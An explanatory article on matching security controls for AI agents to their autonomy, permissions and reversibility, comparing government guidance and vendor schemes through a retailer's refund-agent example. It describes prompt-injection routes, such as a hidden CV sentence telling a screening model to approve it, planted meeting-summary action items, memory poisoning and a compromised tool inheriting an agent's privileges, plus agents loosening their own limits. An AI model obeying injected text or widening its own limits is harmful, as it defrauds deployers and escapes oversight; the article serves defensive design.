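# Matching security controls to the autonomy of AI agents

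## What does it mean to scale controls with an agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, such as a web search, a customer database or a payment system. Scaling controls with an agent's autonomy means requiring stronger safeguards for agents that act with less human direction or approval. Government agencies, software vendors and researchers have proposed versions of this idea, and many also consider what the agent has permission to do and how hard its actions are to undo. Under those proposals, an agent that summarises meetings and an agent that pays suppliers would have different safeguards, even if both use the same model.

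Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what counts as an agent. In *A practical guide to building agents*, OpenAI counts a system as an agent if it controls the workflow, deciding which step comes next and recognising when the work is finished. This excludes a chatbot that answers a question and stops.

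### How text becomes an action

An agent's model only requests operations, and ordinary code outside the model runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude models. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For example, it might call the refund tool with an order number and a sum of $60. The outside code reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The model then makes another request or finishes.

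Code therefore sits between the model's output and its effect on the world, and it can block a request or hold it until a person has reviewed it. Whether a company can add these checks depends on who runs the code. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and has usually finished before the customer's application receives the results. The customer can leave those tools switched off, but generally can't check each call.

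An attacker can cause a harmful request without access to the system through prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. He explains that this is hard to fix. A database can keep commands separate from the data it stores, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so the developer's instructions and a stranger's words reach it in the same form. He thinks there may never be a complete fix, and he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

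A harmful request can also arise without an attacker, because language models often make mistakes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, attributes many of these mistakes to training that rewards plausible answers over admitting ignorance. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after buying a full-fare ticket. No such policy existed, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The chatbot cost the airline money just by giving a wrong answer. With a refund tool, it could have immediately paid the invented discount to every customer who asked.

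A refund request caused by prompt injection looks the same at the refund tool as one the agent makes by mistake. A limit at the tool therefore applies to both, whereas a filter that searches incoming messages for attacks does not prevent the agent's own mistakes.

### Autonomy, action space and reversibility

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without human direction or approval. It depends on what people let the agent do alone, not on how capable the model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision: a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written largely at ExxonMobil, compares the agent to an employee who can do a task well but still needs a manager's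 approval. Most agents today are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures.

An agent can have little discretion over how it does a task and still act without approval. IMDA counts an agent that follows a detailed procedure as less autonomous than one told to use its own judgement, while Feng and colleagues measure only how involved the user is. An agent that applies a fixed refund rule all night with nobody watching would rank low on discretion but high on freedom from approval.

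An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, as determined by its tools and its permissions on those tools. Amazon Web Services calls this "agency". An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action space than one that can also change the records. An agent that operates a computer through screen and keyboard has a very large action space, since it can do whatever a person could do at that computer.

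Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo the effects of an action. It depends more on the action and its surroundings than on the agent. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-code repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Payments are often closer to the second case because they can be hard to undo. JPMorgan Chase has warned customers that it might not be able to reverse transactions they authorised, as Black Enterprise reported in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

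A single agent that handles customer refunds shows how these properties move separately. Suppose a retailer can run it in any of four ways.

| Setting | Action space | Autonomy over refunds | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Reads orders, writes a proposed reply | None: an employee decides and pays | Delete the draft |
| Refunds after approval | Can pay any sum | None: an employee approves each payment | Recover the money |
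| Refunds alone up to a limit | Can pay up to $100 | Full, within the limit | Recover up to $100 a time |
| Refunds alone without limit | Can pay any sum | Full | Recover any sum |

Moving from drafts to approved refunds enlarges the action space because the agent now has a payment tool, but a person still decides on every refund. Moving from approved refunds to small unsupervised ones raises autonomy and shrinks the action space, since the tool now rejects anything above $100. Lifting that limit enlarges the action space again without changing who approves refunds. If the retailer had been sending refunds above $100 to an employee, however, lifting the limit would also raise autonomy by removing that check. Reversibility can change even when autonomy and the action space do not. A retailer that pays in store credit can cancel the credit until the customer spends it, and one that holds every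 payment for a day can stop a bad refund at almost no cost.

Published schemes do not always separate autonomy from reversibility. Zheng and colleagues, for example, describe actions as becoming less reversible as permitted autonomy rises. This reasonably describes which tasks companies hand over at each level, but the two need not change together. A retailer could let the refund agent act entirely alone and still hold every payment for one day so that it could be cancelled.

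### What the controls do

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs harm. For agents, it helps to distinguish access limits, approval gates, monitoring and recovery, because each addresses a different concern.

Limits on access address the size of an agent's action space. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The refund agent might see one customer's orders at a time and hold a payment credential that expires when the case closes. An instruction that forbids refunds above $100 is much weaker than a tool that rejects them, because the model may misread the instruction or an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it. IMDA therefore prefers limits enforced by code. David C relays a stricter rule, that a model processing someone's text should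 have no more privileges than that person. Customers may request refunds but not grant them, so under this rule an agent that reads customers' messages should never issue refunds of any amount on its own.

An approval gate blocks an action until a human approves it, which limits the agent's autonomy by leaving the final decision to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide where the gates go. A gate's value depends on how carefully people review the actions. An employee who approves four hundred refunds in an afternoon may be checking very few of them. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system because it has been right before. It suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how fast they respond.

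Monitoring is another control for autonomous agents, replacing prior checks with records and alarms. It can catch an attack before it succeeds. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls is worth investigating. But agents can act faster than people can watch, and an alarm raised after a payment helps only if someone can still recover the money or at least stop the next payment.

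Recovery controls address reversibility, which is how easily an agent's actions can be undone. They include restoring earlier versions of files, cancelling pending payments and taking a faulty agent offline. Some recovery measures have to be in place before anything goes wrong. Restoring a file from a backup requires someone to have made the backup, and a retailer's one-day hold on refunds protects only payments made after the hold is introduced.

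### The argument for proportion and its rival

Security controls take money to build and staff time to run, and they slow the work that the agent was meant to speed up. Agents also differ greatly in how likely they are to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. An organization with a fixed safety budget therefore prevents more harm by putting its strongest controls on the agents with the greatest expected harm, meaning likelihood multiplied by severity. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) applies this principle to autonomy, with light oversight for agents that execute predefined workflows and more rigorous verification for those that act independently. OpenAI applies it to individual tools, rating each as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as write access, reversibility and financial impact.

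As an invented example, suppose the refund agent issues 10,000 refunds a year of up to $100 each and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and the retailer loses $40 on each wrong refund after recovering what it can. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $40, or $4,000 a year. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends three minutes on each approval, requiring approval for every refund costs $15,000 a year, nearly four times the loss it could prevent. If the $100 limit is removed, five fraudulent refunds of $5,000 would cost $25,000. If 500 genuine refunds a year exceed $100, requiring approval for only those costs $750. It therefore makes sense for the retailer to require approval for large refunds but not small ones.

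IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much autonomy its agent gets. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case study reports lower licensing costs but no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme but not how much harm it prevents.

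The weakest part of this calculation is its estimate of the odds. A 1 per cent error rate is a fair summary of accidental errors, but an attacker who has a working prompt injection will repeat it, and a thousand refunds of $100 come to $100,000 even though each is within the limit. The retailer therefore also needs a cap on the daily total, but the calculation would show this only if the retailer had already thought of the attack.

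The rival view is that every agent should meet a strong control baseline, the minimum set of controls required of every system in a given class, because people will misjudge which agents are dangerous. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies supports this view, describing strong governance, monitoring and human oversight as "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". It gives the example of a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a connected tool that would be rated low-risk if assessed by itself, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments under a trusted identity that makes the logs look normal.

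Even the draft-only refund agent is easy to underrate. If employees send its drafts unread, the agent is making promises on the retailer's behalf, much as Air Canada's chatbot did for the airline. Underrating an agent is also worse than overrating it, because overrating wastes some staff time, while underrating can leave nothing to stop a serious loss.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The same agencies also tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and to choose safeguards accordingly. Much depends on which controls are easy to apply to every agent. Logging, a separate identity for each agent and least privilege mostly take effort at the start, so the case for requiring them everywhere is strong. Approval gates need a person's attention every time, and gates on every action would wear out the reviewers needed for the dangerous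 cases. People still disagree about which controls belong in the baseline and which an organisation can safely leave to an autonomy tier, a named level in a scheme that ranks agents by autonomy, alone or with other factors.

Whether tiers can be relied on in this way depends on whether anyone can determine an agent's tier reliably, and on who determines it once the agent is configurable. Zheng and colleagues require that different reviewers reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* found no standard way of classifying or measuring autonomy across the field. Configuration can also change an agent's tier after it has been assessed. The provider, which builds or supplies the refund agent, may have assessed it with a $100 limit. The deployer, which puts it to use, can delete that limit in a settings page, and the agent then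 belongs in a tier for which nobody has assessed it.

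## What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

Governments and standards bodies generally agree that an agent that could do more harm needs stronger controls, but they leave most of the grading to the organisation that builds or uses it. Some grade individual actions, while others grade the whole system or the organisation that runs it. Singapore and the European Union both name autonomy as a factor. The EU has made it part of a legal duty, but that duty covers only a limited class of systems and does not apply until December 2027.

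### Grading actions by their stakes

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance with five partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance does not define autonomy levels. The agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they give no scale for these factors and no rule for combining them, so two retailers with the same refund agent could reasonably classify its actions differently.

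For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents, and for high-stakes actions they add human approval. For example, a second agent might check a $300 refund against the order record, while a $5,000 refund would need both that check and an employee's approval. The agencies do not define moderate or high stakes, but they give examples of actions where an error would be serious enough to justify a human checkpoint, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, and agents to receive credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use.

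Approval by several agents is the least convincing part of the agencies' advice. Agents that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a malicious message that fools one may also reach the next. The agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms", and describe agents accepting another agent's invented output as true. A second agent helps most when it sees different information. If it reads only the order record and the proposed payment, a customer's message can't influence it directly. Ordinary code could do some of these checks more predictably, such as confirming that a refund does not exceed the price paid.

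### Is there room above "low-risk"?

The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". If organisations followed this literally, the upper tiers of any risk-based scheme would seem unnecessary, because no agent would do the work that calls for the strongest controls.

The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. They also advise organisations to keep high-risk agents in separate domains so that a failure in one does not spread, but an organisation that used agents only for harmless work would have no high-risk agents.

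The advice makes more sense if the limit applies to the task and the approvals to individual actions within it. An agent that answers questions about deliveries has a low-risk task, but it might also have a tool for deleting customer accounts. The agencies want organisations to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own. An approval gate on the deletion tool does this without making account deletion part of the agent's normal job.

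An agent's risk level also depends on whether an organisation judges it before or after applying controls. An agent that can pay any sum to anyone is high-risk, but with a $100 limit, a daily cap and a one-day hold on payments, it might reasonably count as low-risk. The Five Eyes agencies do not say whether their limit refers to risk before or after controls, whereas IMDA asks organisations to evaluate the residual risk, which is the risk left after mitigation, and decide whether they can accept it. If the Five Eyes limit refers to residual risk, it allows many agents that it would otherwise exclude.

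Tiers that rank agents by autonomy alone are compatible with either reading of the limit, because a highly autonomous agent can still do low-risk work. For example, an agent might sort support messages into queues all night, which is low-risk if staff can easily move a misplaced message. The limit mainly rules out the top tiers of schemes that rank agents by potential harm. The agencies present their caution as temporary, advising organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, and to start with low-risk tasks before expanding gradually. Organisations that already run agents in critical systems have exceeded the limit, so they most need the advice on approval and isolation.

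### Dividing risk into likelihood and impact

IMDA describes in more detail what makes an agent risky. Version 1.5 of its framework, published on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, treats risk as a function of the likelihood and impact of harm, and gives a non-exhaustive list of factors for each.

| Factor | Counts towards | Example of lower risk | Example of higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
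| Domain and use case | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can only read a database | Can also change it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Sends emails to outsiders |
| Access to external systems | Both | Uses only trusted internal tools | Reads the open web or sends data to outside services |
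| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Built and maintained in-house | Supplied by a vendor that reveals little |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents hand work to each other |

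The placement of autonomy indicates which controls will help. A set procedure or an approval gate makes a wrong action less likely, while read-only access, a spending limit or a backup reduces the damage if one happens anyway. An agent with less autonomy still needs a backup to make a deleted record easier to restore, and the backup does not make the agent more accurate.

Suppose a retailer's agent closes 1,000 dormant customer accounts a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If each of those 20 mistakes costs $500 to repair, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A stricter procedure that halves the error rate would save $5,000. A backup that cuts the cost of each repair to $25 would save $9,500 and leave the agent's autonomy unchanged. Once the retailer has the backup, the stricter procedure would save only another $250. The right control on autonomy therefore depends on what the organisation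 has already done to reduce impact, which a scheme based only on autonomy would not take into account.

The difference matters more when someone attacks the agent, because an error rate measured in normal use no longer applies. The backup still limits the damage, as long as the agent cannot delete it too.

One of IMDA's case studies shows a company trying to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. Stability Solutions, which builds systems for recording and verifying data, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. It gave the agent that answers outsiders' questions a separate, selected set of data, which limits how much an attacker could extract. Employees also vet outsiders' messages before the agent reads them, which makes a successful attack less likely. The company expects to drop the vetting as the agent improves. The case study gives no figures for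 how many attacks either measure has stopped.

IMDA's division is useful, but its categories overlap. An agent working unattended can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, so autonomy can increase impact as well as likelihood. IMDA recognises that agents may act too fast for people to stop them, but treats this as a separate systemic risk.

Its autonomy factor is also narrower than its definition of autonomy, which includes both the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. The factor covers only whether the agent follows a procedure or uses its own judgement, so an unattended refund agent with a fixed rule would score low. Leaving out human involvement at this stage is defensible, because it is one of the controls that an organisation chooses after assessing the risk. But an organisation that relied on the table alone could easily overlook how long a mistake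 might continue.

IMDA does not assign weights or thresholds to the factors, so the table alone is not enough to place an agent in a tier. Dayos, the automation company that sorts its IT requests into three groups, had to create its own scoring system.

### How closely should people be involved?

IMDA separately describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues. The right-hand column below applies them to the refund agent.

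| Degree of involvement | When the agent needs approval | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | An employee approves each lookup, reply and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as changing a database or making a payment | An employee approves each payment and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | An employee approves refunds above $100 |
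| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit its work later | An employee checks a sample of past refunds |

IMDA ties its advice on approval gates to the agent's actions and does not assign a set of controls to each of these degrees of autonomy. It suggests gates before high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. This advice can conflict with the degrees of autonomy. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, yet an agent at the third degree can make small payments alone. Both parts of the framework are suggestions, so the retailer still has to decide whether an employee must approve a $20 refund.

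IMDA also describes different forms of approval. A reviewer might accept or reject a request to open a database, but edit a complex plan before the agent carries it out. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification. Similarly, a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may stop the agent until someone has looked at it. If no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default.

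CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, shows how approval by type of action can work. According to IMDA's case study, CodeBuddy can read files without asking. A user's approval to edit files lasts one session, but approval to run a command on the computer can be permanent for that project or command. This ordering is odd because a command can often do much more damage than a file edit. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring commands for signs of an attack and asking again when one looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved similar commands.

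Article 14(3) of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk AI system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The Act defines "high-risk" mainly by what a system is for. The category includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a retailer's refund agent normally would not be, however autonomously it worked. Article 14(3) would therefore not require anyone to oversee the refund agent.

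The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels" of autonomy, but the Act doesn't define those levels. Providers must therefore make oversight proportionate to a system's autonomy without a legal scale for measuring it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Legislators could make this control so precise because they tied it to a recognisable use.

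The oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Controls that vary by system, by organisation or not at all

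Security standards often start from a catalogue of controls and then specify which ones an organisation needs. The main American catalogue is SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies choose a low, moderate or high control baseline from it according to how much harm a security failure in the system could cause. This scales controls with impact, but the catalogue was not written for agents.

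NIST plans to adapt the catalogue through control overlays, which customise the controls for a particular technology or setting. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add advice on applying them and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents might, for instance, specify how soon an agent's credentials should expire. NIST proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems in which several agents work together, so the requirements would vary with the system's structure. NIST describes both kinds of system as working with "limited human supervision" but does not distinguish degrees of supervision.

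NIST has not released a public draft of either agent overlay. Its 20 October 2026 update to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) still lists both as proposed use cases. The only overlay text available is an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast outcomes or screen applications. NIST (2026) issued that outline in January and plans two reports from it, one on the general method and one on predictive AI. The October update also renamed the project, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them, so publication alone would not oblige a private company to follow the overlays.

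Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published the final version of *Securing Agentic AI* on 17 June 2026, after a consultation that ended in December 2025. This addendum to CSA's 2024 guidelines on securing AI varies controls by agent, starting from what the agent can do. System owners map the agent's workflow, look for points that an attacker could exploit and choose controls for the risks they find. CSA illustrates this with coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection, at different levels of system autonomy.

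IMDA recommends a related technique called taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. For the refund agent, the retailer would trace a customer's message from the inbox through the model to the payment tool. This would show that the tool needs its own limit, because the message can influence what the model requests. Two equally autonomous agents could need different controls if only one reads messages from strangers. Taint tracing takes more work than looking up a tier, but it connects each control to a specific attack route. CSA's measures are advisory, so system owners decide which to adopt.

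The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, relies more on the type of organisation. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide*, published on 20 April 2026, applies the existing CIS Critical Security Controls to agents. Those controls come with three implementation groups, which sort organisations by their resources and exposure to risk. An organisation with few security staff starts with a basic set of controls, and better-resourced or more exposed organisations add to it. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents and MCP*, from Astrix Security, which helped to write the guide, presents these groups as the way to tailor the work.

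Grading by organisation can leave an individual agent with too few controls or too many. A small shop might follow only the basic set while letting an agent make payments from its main bank account, and a large bank might apply the full set to an agent that books meeting rooms. CIS partly corrects for this in *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, which lists requirements for agents themselves: a strict set of approved tools, access checks on every tool call, full records of actions and mandatory human involvement in high-impact actions. The last requirement would cover the shop's larger payments if the shop recognised them as high-impact.

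CIS also separates agents that run on a provider's systems from those that the organisation hosts or runs locally, because whoever runs the agent controls its memory, logs and tools. A workbook that CIS (2026) released in July lets users filter the safeguards by function, asset type and control domain, but not by the agent's autonomy.

The European standards body ETSI sets minimum cyber security requirements for AI models and systems in general in its standard EN 304 223, now at version 2.1.1. The standard divides duties among roles such as developers and system operators, and does not grade them by autonomy. Its least-privilege rule limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. The rule is the same however many tools an agent has, though an operator has more permissions to justify for an agent with many tools.

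A single baseline avoids arguments about which tier an agent belongs in, and deployers can't escape it by understating an agent's autonomy. But its rules have to suit very different systems, so they will rarely be specific enough to determine, for example, when a refund needs an employee's approval.

When the documents below tie a specific control to a named level, that level describes the stakes of an action or the type of organisation, not the agent's autonomy.

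| Document | Legal force | Graded factors | Named levels | Assigned controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advisory | Impact, likelihood and reversibility of actions | Moderate and high stakes, without definitions | Approval by several agents for moderate stakes, plus a human for high stakes |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Nine factors affecting likelihood or impact | Four degrees of human involvement | None for each degree; approval gates suggested by type of action |
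| EU AI Act, Article 14(3) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk, autonomy and context of use | None for autonomy | Proportionate human oversight |
| NIST agent overlays | None yet | Single-agent or multi-agent system, as proposed | None | None yet |
| CSA addendum | Voluntary | The agent's capabilities and workflow | Examples at different levels of autonomy | Controls chosen for each risk found |
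| CIS guide | Voluntary | The organisation's resources and risk; impact of actions | Three implementation groups | Safeguards by group, plus human involvement in high-impact actions |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | None for autonomy | None | One baseline, with duties divided by role |

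## How do published schemes assign controls to tiers?

A retailer that wants a list of controls for each tier has to look beyond government guidance to schemes from vendors, industry bodies and researchers. In November 2025, the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) published a detailed one, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. It divides agents into four tiers, called scopes, and lists measures for each under six headings: identity, protection of data and memory, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on the agent's actions, and orchestration (how the agent coordinates tools and other systems).

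### One calendar agent at four scopes

AWS uses an agent that arranges meetings to show how the scopes differ.

| Scope | What the calendar agent does | What starts it | Who approves the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | Looks up free times and suggests one | A user's request | The user books the meeting |
| 2: Prescribed agency | Suggests a time and offers to send the invitations | A user's request | The user, before anything goes out |
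| 3: Supervised agency | Picks the best time and sends the invitations | A user's request | Nobody |
| 4: Full agency | Reads that six people agreed to meet on Friday, finds a time and books it | The summary of an earlier meeting | Nobody |

The step from Scope 2 to Scope 3 removes the approval, and the step to Scope 4 removes the request. The step to Scope 4 matters for security because text from a meeting now starts the agent. A participant who got a false action item into the summary could make the agent send unwanted invitations, which would be a nuisance. If the agent had a payment tool, the summary could trigger a payment.

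Two of the six headings, identity and logging, show what AWS adds at each step.

| Scope | Identity | Logging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authenticate the user and the service; give read-only access to the few systems the task needs | Keep local activity logs, track changes and check integrity |
| 2 adds | Verify the identity of the person who approves | Record what the agent recommended and what the person decided |
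| 3 adds | Authenticate the agent itself and delegate an identity to it for actions it takes alone | Record every action, the agent's chain of reasoning and long sessions |
| 4 adds | Verify identity continuously, including proof that the running agent is the expected one | Log behaviour continuously, analyse patterns and link related incidents automatically |

The additions at Scope 2 protect the approval process. Someone who steals an approver's login could approve anything, so AWS also recommends multi-factor authentication for approvers, cryptographically signed decisions and approval tokens that expire. At Scope 3 the agent acts alone in a user's name, so the company needs records that show which actions were the agent's and which were the user's. It also has to stop a user with few permissions from using the agent's wider ones, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.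 For example, an employee who can't open a director's calendar shouldn't be able to learn what is in it by asking the agent to find a meeting time. In AWS's example, the Scope 3 agent books the meeting in the context of the user who made the request.

Deciding whose identity the agent should use is harder at Scope 4. AWS wants it to use the identity of "the user who is asking for the meeting", but in its example nobody directly asked. Six people agreed to meet, and the agent found the agreement in the summary. The company would have to decide whose permissions apply, perhaps the meeting host's, and stronger authentication doesn't settle that.

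Logging requirements increase as approval requirements disappear. AWS expects people to do much more auditing and assessment at Scopes 3 and 4 than at the lower scopes, so a company that drops approvals may save less staff time than it hopes.

AWS is less clear about whether each scope includes the controls of the scopes below it. It lists user and service authentication at Scopes 1 to 3 but not at Scope 4, though an agent with more freedom is unlikely to need less authentication. In Stanford University's guidance, by contrast, the list for higher-risk systems explicitly includes the actions for low and moderate risk.

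### Where a single ladder fails

AWS recommends permission limits to control agency (its term for the action space) and oversight to control autonomy. It notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, but in its comparison of the four scopes, both rise together from none to limited, high and full.

An accounts agent that can pay suppliers, change salaries and edit customer records, but needs approval for every action, doesn't fit neatly into any of the AWS scopes. Scope 2 is the closest because its agents also need approval. But many Scope 2 controls protect the approval process, and if an attacker gets past that, the damage depends on the agent's wide permissions. Running each tool in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, would help limit the damage, but AWS introduces sandboxed tools only at Scope 3, for agents that act without approval.

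AWS's own calendar agent shows the same problem. It reads calendars and sends invitations at both Scope 2 and Scope 3, and the only difference is that Scope 3 removes the approval step. Yet AWS rates the agent's agency as limited at Scope 2 and high at Scope 3. This is partly because AWS also describes an agent with full agency as one that works out for itself how to reach a goal. IMDA counts that discretion over method as part of autonomy.

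Some of the entries are abilities of the agent rather than controls. Under orchestration, AWS lists cross-session learning and dynamic service discovery for Scope 4. Each creates a need for a control. An agent that learns across sessions needs a check on what it stores, because an attacker who plants false information in its memory can influence many later decisions. AWS warns of this attack in its introduction, but its entries for data, memory and state protection mostly concern access permissions.

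Two other Scope 4 entries, "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation", could be dangerous if a company took them literally. AWS's shorter overview, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, says a Scope 4 agent must never operate outside its designed purpose. Elsewhere, AWS recommends that companies put fixed, deterministic controls outside the agent. A company could sensibly combine this advice by letting software tighten the limits automatically but requiring a person to loosen them.

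### A grid instead of a ladder

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Ken Huang (2025) proposed separating what an agent can do from how independently it does it. He scores each dimension from 1 to 3, which gives a grid of nine cells, each with its own controls. He multiplies the two scores to get a risk score. Huang co-chairs the AI safety working group of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that published the article in December 2025.

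| | Low autonomy: people approve most or all actions | Medium autonomy: people approve high-risk actions | High autonomy: people review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The accounts agent now fits in the bottom left cell. Huang's controls for that cell include approval of the complete workflow, separate checks on reading and writing, and end-to-end monitoring. The top right cell suits a fraud detection agent that searches payment records continuously without anyone starting it, but can only raise alerts. The AWS scopes fit this agent poorly because it is read-only like Scope 1 but starts its own work like Scope 4.

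The main danger is that the fraud agent could expose many customers' data. Huang suggests capping it at 100,000 queries an hour and raising an alarm if a single session accesses more than 50,000 customer records. He also objects to AWS's name for Scope 1, "no agency", because a read-only agent still chooses where to search and how to combine what it finds. A company that took the name literally might overlook how much such an agent can reveal.

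A grid also lets a company change one property at a time. In Huang's sample plan, an agent earns high autonomy while it has read-only access. After about a year, the company gives it write access and moves it back to medium autonomy, then restores high autonomy six months later. On AWS's ladder, more permission always comes with more autonomy, so no step adds permission while lowering autonomy.

Huang's scores are weaker than the grid. The fraud agent scores 3, which requires enhanced monitoring, while an agent that writes only with approval scores 2 and needs just standard controls. Yet Huang argues in the same article that the fraud agent is inherently lower risk because it cannot change anything. The contradiction comes from the numbers he chose, since the order would reverse if writing scored 4 instead of 2. He gives no data to support either value.

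The grid also doesn't account for what the agent can change. At Scope 4, AWS's calendar agent reads calendars and books meetings on its own, so it scores 9. Huang's example of a 9 is a security agent that can suspend accounts and cut machines off from the network during an attack. For that agent he recommends a second AI system to check its decisions, a hardware kill switch and a mathematical proof that its actions keep the system safe. Few companies would want to pay for those controls on a calendar agent.

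### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues, whose levels IMDA adapted, name each level after the user's role and leave out permissions. They illustrate all five levels with the same research agent, which a user asks to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the research agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work |
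| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, divide the tasks and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for feedback | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login or a sign-off | Approve or reject, and supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

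Every row has the same model, tools and computer, which is how Feng and colleagues support their claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. If they are right, a good score on a capability test does not by itself justify raising an agent's autonomy level, and a company that finds an agent too risky can lower its level without replacing the model.

An agent's autonomy level is harder to separate from its capability at Level 4. A Level 4 agent should ask for approval before consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle to recognise which actions those are. If the model makes that judgement, the autonomy level depends on the model's capability. The two are easiest to separate when software outside the model enforces the approval gates, for example by blocking every payment above $100.

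The "user" can also be an AI agent. A Level 2 agent might collaborate closely with another agent while no person watches either. For security, a company would need to record both the user's role and who or what fills it.

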